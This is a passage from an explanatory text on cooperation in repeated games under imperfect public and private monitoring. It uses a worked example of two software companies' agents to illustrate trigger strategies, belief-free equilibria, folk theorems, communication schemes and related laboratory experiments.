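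Porter also showed that the firms do best if they restrict output less than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal times, but they are less tempted to cheat and need fewer and shorter price wars. The model does not explain how firms, or learning algorithms, would reach such an arrangement.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the two software companies run each week's deliveries through a shared test suite, which reports a single pass or fail for both. The suite reports a fail with probability p (the false-alarm rate) if both agents worked carefully, and with probability q (the detection rate) if either was careless. After a fail, both agents work carelessly for a while and then resume careful work.

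Let D be the total cost of one punishment to each agent, in points and discounted to the current week. An agent that works carefully gets R and expects to lose pD. An agent that works carelessly gets T and expects to lose qD. Careful work pays if

R − pD ≥ T − qD, that is, if D ≥ (T − R) / (q − p).

Any harsher punishment would only make false alarms more expensive, so the best D is the smallest one that satisfies the condition. The average payoff per week is then

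V = R − pD = R − p(T − R) / (q − p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a punishment has to take away 2/0.8 = 2.5 points. Careful agents are punished after one week in ten, so they lose an average of 0.25 points a week, which leaves V = 2.75. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, V is 2.98, so the better tests are worth at most 0.23 points a week to each agent.

The discount factor, δ, does not appear in the formula. Patient agents face false alarms just as often and lose the same 2.5 points each time, so no amount of patience raises V above 2.75. Patience only determines whether the agents have a harsh enough punishment available. The harshest one they can impose together is permanent mutual defection, which makes them lose δ(V − P)/(1 − δ), or 15.75 points at δ = 0.9.

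They need far less than that. At δ = 0.9, one week of mutual defection is too little. Two weeks lose the agents 2.92 points, slightly more than necessary, which lowers V to 2.71. If the agents use a shared random draw to add the second week only 65% of the time, they get the full 2.75. Agents that defect forever after the first failed test average only 2.05.

With the payoffs used here, a harsh enough punishment exists if δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p). This threshold is 0.59 for the weaker tests and 0.51 for the better ones, compared with 0.5 under perfect monitoring.

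The threat of punishment only works if the agents have something to lose, so V has to exceed P. Rearranging V > P gives

q/p > (T − P) / (R − P),

which is 2 here. A fail has to be more than twice as likely after careless work as after careful work. A test suite that catches every careless delivery but also fails half of the careful ones can't sustain cooperation in this way, however patient the agents are. A suite that catches only 5% of careless deliveries and fails 1% of careful ones can, with V = 2.5, but δ has to be at least 0.97.

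### Which signals to punish

The formula for V can also be written as R − (T − R)/(q/p − 1), so the best payoff depends on the signal only through the ratio q/p. Agents that can choose what counts as a bad signal should therefore punish only on the clearest evidence, as long as that evidence appears often enough for the threat of punishment to deter defection.

Suppose that careful work fails the tests in 10% of weeks and that one in ten of those failures is an outright crash, so careful work crashes in 1% of weeks. Careless work fails in 90% of weeks and crashes in 40%. If the agents ignore ordinary failures and punish only crashes, the ratio rises from 9 to 40 and V from 2.75 to 2.95. Each punishment then has to take away 5.1 points, which at δ = 0.9 requires between three and four weeks of mutual defection. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a set of notes on this literature, quotes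 the economist David Pearce making the same point about cartels. Firms that punish a wider range of prices more mildly usually lose efficiency, because the wider range is worse at separating good behavior from bad.

Kandori proved in 1992 that a more accurate public signal can enlarge, but never shrink, the set of payoffs that agents can reach in equilibrium, because agents can always make a good signal worse. For example, if their tests have p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, they can use a shared random draw to reverse about 9.2% of the results, which gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. They can therefore do anything with the better tests that they could do with the worse ones.

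"More accurate" has to mean this, because a stricter test suite can catch more careless work and still lower V. If the suite raises q from 0.9 to 0.99 but also raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, V falls from 2.75 to 2.13.

### How to find the best equilibrium

Trigger strategies are only one of endlessly many ways agents could base their behavior on the entire history of public signals. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found a way to search all of them at once. To choose today's action, an agent only needs to know the average payoff it can expect from tomorrow on after each possible signal. The method therefore works with these payoffs instead of whole strategies.

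The method starts with a set of payoffs that the agents might be able to promise each other. A payoff passes if the agents can deliver it by choosing actions for today and, for each signal, a promised future payoff from the same set. Today's payoff, weighted by 1 − δ, and the expected promised payoff, weighted by δ, must add up to the payoff being tested, and neither agent may gain by choosing a different action today. If every payoff passes, the set is "self-generating", and all of its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs.

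Take the two payoffs 2.75 and 1, with p = 0.1, q = 0.9 and δ = 0.9. The agents can deliver 1 by both defecting today and promising 1 whatever the signal. To deliver 2.75, both cooperate today. After a pass they promise 2.75 again. After a fail they draw lots, with a 16% chance of moving to 1 for good, so the expected promise is 2.47. An agent that cooperates then gets

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2.75 + 0.1 × 2.47) = 2.75,

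and one that defects gets

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 2.75 + 0.9 × 2.47) = 2.75.

Defecting gains nothing, so both payoffs pass.

The method finds all equilibrium payoffs by starting with every payoff the game allows and repeatedly discarding those the agents cannot deliver, until none are left to discard. If the agents always treat each other alike and the highest future payoff they can still promise is w, the most they can deliver is 0.3 + 0.9w − 0.025, where the last term is the payoff lost to false alarms. Starting from 3, the best payoff falls to 2.975, then 2.953, then 2.932, and eventually settles at 2.75. No arrangement that rewards and punishes both agents equally does better than this, unless the agents randomize their work.

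Pearce and colleagues also proved that the agents need to use only the extreme points of the set as promises, and called this the "bang-bang" property. In the example, the agents promise only 2.75 or 1. Pearce and colleagues also show that the set of average payoffs grows as agents become more patient, though it may still not include the payoff from full cooperation, as is the case here.

### Signals that show who defected

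In all these examples, both agents suffer for every bad signal, which is unavoidable if the signal doesn't show which of them defected. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) constructed a partnership of this kind, in which the partners see only their joint result, and showed that its equilibria remain inefficient however patient the partners are. Green and Porter's firms have the same problem, since they couldn't punish one firm alone even if they suspected it of cheating.

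Suppose instead that the test suite reports a separate result for each agent, each wrong 5% of the time, and both agents see both results. When one agent fails, the pair can shift some of that agent's future payoff to the other instead of destroying it. For example, an agent that fails alone could owe the other a week, in which it works carefully while the other may be careless. If it passes that week, the debt is settled, and if it fails again, it owes another week. If both fail in the same week, neither owes anything.

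This is a form of contrition in which public test results determine who is at fault, and both agents accept even incorrect results.

In the long run, about 9% of weeks are one-sided, and the agents' payoffs average 2.95. At δ = 0.9, each agent expects 2.96 at the start. Working carelessly once lowers an agent's expected payoff to 2.91, because its chance of ending up owing a week rises from 5% to 90%. An agent that already owes a week expects 2.65 if it makes up the week and 2.50 if it refuses. Neither agent gains by breaking the rule, so the rule is an equilibrium, unlike generous tit-for-tat at the same error rate.

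If the companies saw only whether both deliveries had passed, p would be 0.0975, q would be 0.9525, and the best payoff from joint punishment would be 2.77. Reporting the two results separately therefore removes four fifths of the loss without making either test more reliable.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient agents can avoid nearly all of the loss that unreliable signals cause. A folk theorem states that patient agents can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure on its own. The main condition is that there is some combination of actions from which a deviation by one agent never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other.

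The rest of the loss in the example comes from one-sided weeks, each of which yields 5 points in total instead of 6. If the agents kept a running account instead of settling every debt immediately, most of A's and B's failures would cancel out, and the agents would need one-sided weeks only when the balance became large. More patient agents can let the balance grow further, which is roughly why their payoffs get closer to 3.

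The number of possible signals also matters. According to *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a summary of the theorem, the condition generally holds if there are at least as many possible signals as the two agents have actions between them. Each agent has two actions here, so they need four signals. Two separate pass-or-fail results provide four, while a single joint result provides two. In a passage quoted in the summary, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin attribute the inefficiency in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's example to its small number of signals.

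### When faster agents cooperate less

Software agents can interact many times a second. Under perfect monitoring, this speed makes cooperation easier because a defector gains less before the other agent responds. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that speed can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. The paper separates three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: lowering the interest rate, shortening the period during which agents must keep the same action, and reporting information sooner. With imperfect monitoring, lowering the interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes always make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

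Suppose the evidence about work quality is a stream of small, noisy measurements. Added up over a week, they give a score that follows a bell curve. A cutoff halfway between the typical careful and careless scores would misclassify each kind of work 10% of the time. The agents use a discount factor of 0.9 per week. The rows of the table differ only in how often the agents see the measurements and can change their behavior. In each row, they punish both sides after a bad score and use whatever cutoff works best.

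| Agents see results and can react | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| Once a week | 2.999 |
| Once a day | 2.87 |
| Four times a day | 2.39 |
| Every hour | 1.00 |

The weekly agents do so well because they punish only extremely bad scores, which careful work almost never produces. With shorter rounds, the difference in scores between careful and careless work shrinks faster than the noise does. In a single hour, a bad score is almost as likely after careful work as after careless work. Scores bad enough to be convincing evidence of careless work still occur, but too rarely to deter it, so the hourly agents can't cooperate at all.

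The hourly agents can't just wait for the weekly total, because they see the running score. By Thursday an agent may know that its total is safe whatever it does, and then it has no reason to keep working carefully.

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, proves a general result of this kind for two firms that sell the same product and compete in quantities. If information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond quickly, they cannot collude at all. Letting them treat each other differently or pay each other doesn't help. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in their working paper that payments fail because signals about the firms' combined behavior are a poor basis for rewarding or punishing either firm individually.

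Some evidence suggests that people also lose the advantage of reacting quickly. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, ran a laboratory market with noisy price information and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. The theory predicted that collusion would rise and then fall as players became able to react faster. In the experiment, being able to react quickly no longer helped collusion once monitoring was imperfect.

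### Ways to limit the damage from speed

Delaying the results can help. In the joint-test example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the companies could release the results only every two weeks, and the agents could punish only if the tests failed in both weeks. The tests fail in both weeks 1% of the time if both agents work carefully, and 9% of the time if one agent is careless in one week. The punishment now has to be 25 points instead of 2.5, but careful agents lose an average of 0.25 points every two weeks instead of every week. At δ = 0.95, this raises V from 2.75 to 2.87.

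At δ = 0.9 the delay fails, because the agents would lose only about 15 points even from permanent defection. It also fails if the agents can learn the results some other way. B's agent, for example, would immediately notice a crash on its own machines.

Shortening the rounds also weakens evidence from sudden events less than it weakens gradual evidence. If careless work causes crashes at forty times the rate of careful work, the ratio is about forty whether a round lasts a week or a second. Shorter rounds reduce the chance of a crash in each round, but they reduce the gain from defecting in that round by the same proportion. *Continuous time limits* extends Abreu and colleagues' finding about this kind of bad news. It considers a patient player facing short-sighted ones, and finds that efficiency is more likely when cheating makes the combined results more erratic.

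A third way to sustain cooperation is to use signals that identify the defector. *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time* (Bernard and Frei, 2016) proves a folk theorem for agents that act continuously and see a public signal with continuous noise. Continuous noise alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation. The hourly agents in the table fail because they also have to punish both sides together.

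### How much information patience can replace

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put patience and information into one inequality. In any equilibrium, for any deviation an agent could make,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

The gain, detectability and variance are averages over the whole relationship. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It equals the squared change in each signal's probability, divided by that signal's probability without the deviation, summed over all signals. Detectability is 0.17 for a pass-or-fail signal that is right 60% of the time and 17 for one that is right 95% of the time.

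The inequality holds whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all of them and tells each agent what to do. If the inequality rules out cooperation, the agents cannot restore it by sharing the same information differently.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the inequality to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, with a separate signal about each agent. If signals are right 55% of the time and δ = 0.9, the agents' average payoff can be at most 0.5. Raising δ to 0.99 raises the limit to 0.95. If signals are right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.999 even at δ = 0.9, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. These limits are only upper bounds, and agents may well achieve less.

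They also prove a partial converse for public signals that give independent information about each agent. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare relative to 1 − δ, the agents can reach almost any payoffs that improve on those they would get without repetition. When evidence arrives gradually, shorter rounds hardly change the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, because both fall in roughly the same proportion. Cooperation between agents with separate signals therefore depends on how patient they are per day or per week. Interacting a thousand times as often gains them little, but they don't lose cooperation as the hourly agents did.

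A shared signal becomes less useful as more agents depend on it. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study large groups in which independent noise affects each player. They show that cooperation is impossible if the information the monitoring system can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A single pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit per round however many agents it covers, so with a thousand agents it provides at most a thousandth of a bit per agent.

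## Can cooperation last when each agent sees only its own private signal?

Under private monitoring, an agent that sees a bad signal can't tell whether the other agent knows anything went wrong. This undermines the threat of punishment even when errors are extremely rare, and simple trigger strategies stop working. Economists have found several kinds of equilibrium that sustain cooperation, though most require agents to randomize.

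### Why nobody wants to punish

Suppose both companies' agents plan to play grim trigger, each misreads 5% of moves, and their errors are independent. In week one, B's agent cooperates and gets a bad signal. It knows that grim trigger always starts with cooperation, so it concludes that the signal is wrong. It also knows there is a 95% chance that A's agent saw a good signal and is about to cooperate again.

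At δ = 0.9, B's agent would average 1.40 from then on if it started punishing, and 2.07 if it ignored the signal and carried on with grim trigger. So it ignores the signal, and A's agent would do the same. But then defecting in week one has no consequences, so both agents gain by doing it and the plan fails.

More accurate signals don't help. If only one signal in a thousand is wrong, B's agent is 99.9% sure that A's agent noticed nothing, so it has even less reason to punish. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, conclude that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the signals are.

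The economist Hitoshi Matsushima gave a general version of the argument. He assumes that signals are independent, that agents never randomize, and that an agent acts the same way whenever it holds the same beliefs about what the other has seen. Under these conditions, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both agents to defect in every round.

An agent that started out unsure whether its partner was selfish would treat a bad signal as evidence of selfishness. But in the equilibrium above, each agent is certain that the other will cooperate.

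### Missing common knowledge

When a shared test fails, both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Private signals never produce it. In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how much difference the lack of common knowledge can make.

In this game, two players each choose a safe or a risky action. The risky action pays off only if conditions are good and both players choose it, and a player who chooses it alone loses more than the two could have gained. Conditions are usually bad, and only the first player learns what they are. If they are good, her computer emails the second player, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost.

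Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Her message probably got lost, since the reply could only get lost if the message had arrived. In that case the second player has heard nothing and chooses the safe action, so she should too. A second player who received one message but no answer to his confirmation reasons the same way. His confirmation probably got lost, so the first player will choose the safe action and he should too. The argument extends to any number of messages, so the players never take the risky action.

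Starting a punishment after a private signal is similar. B's agent would be willing to stop cooperating if A's agent were about to stop too, but it can infer almost nothing about what A's agent saw from its own signal about A's work. Messages between the agents could restore some public information. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to let each other see their sales.

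### Starting with a random draw

One solution is to make cooperation uncertain from the start, so that a bad signal is evidence that the other agent is defecting. In Tadashi Sekiguchi's 1997 approach, each agent secretly chooses at random whether to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. If A's agent chose grim trigger with probability 75%, a bad signal in week one raises the chance that it is a permanent defector from 25% to 86%, so B's agent does better if it stops cooperating.

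The probabilities have to leave each agent indifferent between the two strategies, since otherwise it wouldn't randomize. They also have to make punishment worthwhile after every later bad signal, which is hard when the agents are patient. At δ = 0.9, the agents are indifferent if each plays grim trigger with a probability of only 13%. But after two good signals followed by a bad one, B's agent still believes there is a 39% chance that A's agent is about to cooperate. That is high enough for B's agent to forgive the bad signal, so the threat of punishment fails again.

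Sekiguchi avoids this problem by splitting the relationship into several separate games. With five games, weeks 1, 6, 11 and so on belong to one game, weeks 2, 7, 12 and so on to another, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The discount factor within each game is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The agents start each game with grim trigger 75% of the time, and every bad signal justifies punishment. Their average payoff is 2.26, well below 3 but more than twice the payoff from permanent defection.

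The average gets closer to 3 as errors become rarer. According to Sugaya, Sekiguchi proved that agents can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation if monitoring is almost perfect. *Belief-based equilibria in the repeated prisoners' dilemma with private monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2002) extended the result to a folk theorem. Theorists call these equilibria belief-based because each agent must track how likely it is that the other is still cooperating.

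Aoyagi and colleagues point out that if agents meet at random in a large population, some can always defect while the rest play grim trigger, so no agent needs to choose its own strategy at random.

### Signals that are almost public

Bad signals also become useful if they are almost public, as when both companies run the same tests on similar machines. An agent that sees a failure can then be fairly sure that the other agent saw it too and expects punishment to start. Jehiel and Samuelson credit George Mailath and Stephen Morris with a folk theorem for such signals.

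This works even if the tests are often wrong, as long as they are wrong for both agents at once. Trigger strategies can therefore do worse with independent private signals that are each 99% accurate than with a flawed test that both agents run.

### Keeping the other agent indifferent

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each agent's strategy remains optimal whatever the other agent's private history is, so neither needs to work out what the other has seen. Piccione (2002), in *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed the first such equilibria that sustain cooperation under private monitoring. Each agent randomizes so that the other is exactly indifferent between cooperating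 and defecting in every round. An indifferent agent loses nothing by punishing, so it has no reason to ignore a bad signal.

Let W_C be the average payoff A's agent can expect from now on if B's agent is about to cooperate, and W_D the average payoff it can expect if B's agent is about to defect. B's agent sets its probability of cooperating next based on its own last move and the signal it saw. A bad signal lowers this probability by k_C if B's agent has just cooperated and by k_D if it has just defected.

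If A's agent defects while B's agent cooperates, it gains T − R in that round. It also raises the chance of a bad signal from ε to 1 − ε, which makes B's agent less likely to cooperate in the next round. A's agent is indifferent if the gain and the loss are equal:

(1 − δ)(T − R) = δ(1 − 2ε) k_C (W_C − W_D).

If B's agent defects, the gain from defecting is P − S, and the condition is

(1 − δ)(P − S) = δ(1 − 2ε) k_D (W_C − W_D).

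The sucker's payoff, S, matters because an agent must now sometimes decide whether to cooperate with a partner that is punishing it. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so k_C must be twice k_D.

The agents do best if they always cooperate after cooperating and seeing a good signal. Then A's agent, if it cooperates, gets

W_C = (1 − δ)R + δ(W_C − ε k_C (W_C − W_D)).

Substituting the first indifference condition gives

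W_C = R − ε(T − R)/(1 − 2ε).

This payoff is 2.89 at a 5% error rate and 2.75 at 10%. The best joint punishment based on a public signal gives the same payoff if the false-alarm rate is ε and the detection rate is 1 − ε.

Several strategies satisfy these equations. In the most forgiving one, the agent always cooperates after a good signal. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, this gives W_C = 2.889, W_D = 2.594, k_C = 0.84 and k_D = 0.42. The table shows how likely B's agent is to cooperate in the next round.

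| B's own last move | After a good signal | After a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 100% | 16% |
| Defected | 100% | 58% |

To check the numbers, suppose B's agent is about to cooperate. If A's agent cooperates too, B's agent cooperates again in the next round with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.958. A's agent then gets

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.958 × 2.889 + 0.042 × 2.594) = 2.889.

If A's agent defects, B's agent cooperates in the next round with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.203, and A's agent gets

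0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.203 × 2.889 + 0.797 × 2.594) = 2.889.

The two choices are also equally good if B's agent is about to defect. So every strategy, including permanent defection, averages 2.889 against this rule.

The rule is a version of generous tit-for-tat in which an agent forgives more readily after it has defected itself. Two agents that use it average 2.85 in the long run, slightly less than the 2.91 of agents that forgive one defection in three. But neither agent can gain by switching to another strategy, which was not true of any rule in the earlier comparison.

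At a 5% error rate, rules of this kind exist if δ is at least 0.55. With these payoffs, no amount of patience is enough once the error rate reaches 2/7, or about 29%.

### Judging many rounds at once

The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula for W_C, so greater patience doesn't help agents that use these rules. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, note that belief-free equilibria can't reach full efficiency when monitoring is imperfect. To do better, agents have to judge each other over many rounds at a time.

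Suppose B's agent reviews A's work only once every hundred weeks and counts the bad signals. At a 5% error rate, careful work produces about five bad signals per review, and it produces more than fifteen in fewer than one review in 10,000. B's agent can punish only when the count is very high, so it almost never punishes a careful agent. The penalties also have to deter A's agent from being careless for a few of those weeks.

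According to Jehiel and Samuelson, Matsushima and later Yuichi Yamamoto used such review phases to prove folk theorems for signals that are far from accurate. Their constructions rely on independent signals, which prevent A's agent from tracking its own review and relaxing once it is sure to pass, as it could with a running weekly score. Yamamoto's *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* covers prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, and its results still hold if the signals are slightly correlated.

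Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski (2006) extended the folk theorem to games other than the prisoner's dilemma, provided that monitoring is almost perfect. They divided the repeated game into long blocks of rounds. For each block, an agent has one strategy that is generous to the other agent and one that is harsh. Both are optimal at the start of the block whatever has happened before, so the agent can choose between them based on how the other behaved in the previous block. Agents don't have to be indifferent between their actions within a block.

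Sugaya combined these ideas into a folk theorem that covers almost all private signals, whether accurate or inaccurate, independent or correlated. In his construction, the agents begin each block by telling each other whether they will be generous or harsh. They then play many rounds while reviewing each other, and at the end they report what they saw. The agents don't need a separate channel because they encode their messages in their moves. For example, the companies' agents could use careful and careless weeks as a two-symbol code, repeating each symbol often enough to overcome misreadings.

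The theorem requires that each agent can receive enough different signals. For two agents with two actions each, Sugaya's proof needs at least six. A pass-or-fail result has too few, but a test score with six levels could be enough. Sugaya and Yamamoto report that a folk theorem still holds, under stronger conditions, when agents don't know at first how their signals depend on each other's actions. This may well be true of software agents, since few will know their own error rates.

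All these theorems describe what becomes possible as δ approaches 1. They do not show that a hundred-round review would work for agents with δ = 0.9, let alone that such agents could exchange messages by deliberately working carelessly.

### Are these equilibria believable?

Belief-free strategies depend on exact probabilities. The rule in the table was calculated for a 5% error rate. If B's agent uses it but misreads 10% of moves, A's agent averages 2.97 by always defecting and 2.78 by always cooperating. B's agent can't solve this by retaliating more than necessary, because A's agent would then strictly prefer to cooperate. B's agent would know this, so it would again have no reason to treat a bad signal as evidence of defection.

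Small changes in payoffs cause a related problem. Suppose the price of computing time varies a little from week to week, and each company knows only its own price. An agent that was indifferent between careful and careless work will now work carefully when computing is cheap and carelessly when it is expensive. It ignores what it saw last week, because both moves were equally good after every signal. Its behavior then no longer responds to the other agent's, so the incentive to cooperate disappears. Game theorists call a randomized equilibrium purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria with such private disturbances as the disturbances shrink to zero. Jehiel and Samuelson list purifiability as a potential difficulty for belief-free equilibria.

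Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. For example, in a population that uses the rule in the table, a permanent defector earns 2.89, the same as everyone else. Against a permanent defector, however, another permanent defector earns 1, while an agent that follows the rule earns only 0.53. Once there are a few permanent defectors, they therefore earn more overall and keep spreading.

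Complexity is a weaker objection, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. Ely and colleagues prove that a machine with only two internal states can produce any belief-free equilibrium payoff, given a public random signal. Sugaya's construction is far more complicated. In most other games the simple strategies aren't enough, because Ely and colleagues find that belief-free equilibria reach only some of the payoffs a folk theorem would cover.

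Software can also randomize much more precisely than people can. If a company installs a rule and never changes it, the rule keeps working even though the agent has no positive reason to follow it. This doesn't help if the company keeps training the agent to earn more, because training would respond to the small payoff differences that upset the balance.

Belief-based equilibria are less exposed to this problem. After the initial draw, an agent normally strictly prefers the action its strategy prescribes, and a mixed population can replace the draw.

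Jehiel and Samuelson propose a different model, in which agents cooperate because they misunderstand each other. The agents learn what to expect from a record of earlier games between other players, which lists everyone's actions but not the signals they saw. Each agent sorts the situations in the record into a few groups, such as "nobody has defected yet" and "somebody has defected", and calculates how often players cooperated in each. In one example, the rates are 5/8 and 1/4.

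The agent then assumes that its own partner follows these rates, as if the partner could see every defection. It believes that defecting would make its partner much less likely to cooperate, so it has a reason to cooperate first. Jehiel and Samuelson give conditions under which such mistaken models sustain cooperation and produce a record that leads agents to form the same models again.

### Do people cooperate without a shared signal?

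Aoyagi and colleagues tested 206 people in a laboratory at New York University. Players were paired for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.9, and they got new partners when it ended. One group saw each other's actual moves. The other two groups instead saw signals of the moves, which were wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring each player saw only the signal about the other's move.

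Average payoffs and the amount of chance in them were the same in all three groups. The temptation to defect was mild. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0, defecting gained a player 0.36, compared with 1 in the software example. The first three rows of the table cover the last four games of each session, when the players had experience.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
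|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Estimated share with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People who saw only private signals cooperated as often as people who saw everything. They were also more lenient, meaning they didn't necessarily defect after a single bad signal. One of their more common strategies was to keep a running score of good and bad signals, limited to between −2 and 2, and cooperate unless the score was negative. The published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concludes that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

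The unravelling argument assumes that every player is certain the other will cooperate, so these results don't contradict it. About 39% of the players under private monitoring defected in the first round. A player who knew this and saw a bad signal should have put the chance that the other player had really defected at 85%. The mix of cooperators and defectors made bad signals informative, much as Sekiguchi's random draw does.

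The belief-free equilibria matched the players' behavior less well. The simplest one predicts that players respond more strongly to signals when the signals are noisy. After a bad signal, the probability of cooperation should fall by 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and by 37 points under public and private monitoring. The actual drops, averaged over players, were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private.

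Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested this prediction more directly. In their experiment, 224 University of Tokyo students played with private signals that were right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% for the other half. The chance of another round was 29/30, and the temptation to defect was even milder, at 0.22 on the same scale. The last row of the table gives the drop that would make the other player indifferent.

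| | Signals 90% right | Signals 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 91% | 75% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 85% | 60% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Drop after a bad signal | 36 points | 29 points |
| Drop in a generous tit-for-tat equilibrium | 24 points | 47 points |

Kayaba and colleagues estimate that more than half of the players in each group used some form of generous tit-for-tat. But only 13% of the players with accurate signals and 5% of those with inaccurate ones used a version that retaliated about as strongly as the equilibrium requires.

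When signals were inaccurate, players retaliated far too little to make defection unprofitable. Defecting gained a player 10 points in the current round. If the partner reacted only to the latest signal, the defector then lost about 6 points in the next round when signals were 70% accurate, and about 16 when they were 90% accurate. So at 70% accuracy, a player could have earned more by always defecting, yet players cooperated 60% of the time. Most of them either didn't notice the opportunity or didn't want to use it. An agent trained to maximize its payoff might notice it and use it.

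Other experiments are less favorable to cooperation under noise. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that players' payoffs fell as a public signal became noisier. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added random shocks to payoffs, left players to infer their partners' actions, and found less cooperation than without the shocks. Players without noise mostly used tit-for-tat, while those with noise leaned toward permanent defection or grim trigger.

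The players in the New York and Tokyo experiments received a clear signal with a known error rate. Evans and Sesmero's players had to infer their partner's move from their own payoff and a hint about their partner's payoff, and they often got it wrong. An agent deciding whether crashed code means careless work is more like Evans and Sesmero's players.

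## Can messages and reputation replace direct observation?

Agents with private signals can tell each other what they saw. If both report truthfully after every round, they have a shared record again and can agree on when a punishment starts and ends. In 1998 Olivier Compte and, independently, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima used this idea to prove folk theorems for private monitoring. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs, so the theory has to explain why an agent would tell the truth.

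### Why an agent would report truthfully

With separate public test results, the two companies' agents did well under a rule that made an agent owe the other a week of one-sided work if it failed alone. That rule fails if B's agent is the only witness to A's work. B's agent would report a failure every week, because each bad report would let it work carelessly for a week at A's expense. If the rule instead punished both agents after a bad report, B's agent would lose by making one, so it would not report bad signals.

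B's agent has no reason to lie if its report leaves its own future payoff unchanged. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, construct an equilibrium with this property. Applied to the two companies, it works as follows:

1. Both agents work carefully, and each reports whether the other's work looked careful.
2. A shared random draw picks one of the two reports, and the agents ignore the other one. An agent therefore can't escape punishment by accusing its accuser.
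3. If the chosen report is good, cooperation continues. If it is bad, both agents work carelessly for a week. In the week after that, the accused agent works carefully while the accuser may be careless.
4. The accuser then reports on that last week. After a good report cooperation resumes, and after a bad one the punishment starts again.

With the payoffs used here, a 5% error rate and δ = 0.9, the agents average 2.89 points a week. Relative to that average, the accuser loses 1.89 points in the week of mutual defection and gains 2.11 in the next, which is worth 1.90 after discounting. The accuser therefore comes out almost exactly even, and a rare extra week of mutual defection removes the remaining difference. The accused agent loses 1.89 points and then another 2.60. Because the agents ignore half of all reports, this loss is slightly too small to deter careless work, so they have to repeat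 the two weeks in about one case in nine.

With separate public test results, the agents averaged 2.95 and could pass one agent's loss on to the other. Doing that here would reward false accusations. The payoff here, 2.89, equals that of the best belief-free equilibrium, but the arrangement is more robust. As Dvorak and Fehrler point out, an agent can strictly prefer to cooperate while cooperation lasts, so the equilibrium survives Heller's stability test.

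Only the reports still depend on agents being indifferent between lying and telling the truth. That is a weakness if the companies compete, because B's company may gain something from A's troubles that isn't in the payoff table. Even a small gain would make B's agent lie.

Adding a third agent reduces what the group loses by keeping reports honest. If C's agent belongs to the same arrangement, it can receive whatever A's agent loses because of B's report. B's agent still gains nothing by lying, and the group as a whole loses nothing. Kandori and Matsushima's theorem for three or more players uses such transfers.

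### Why agents sometimes delay their reports

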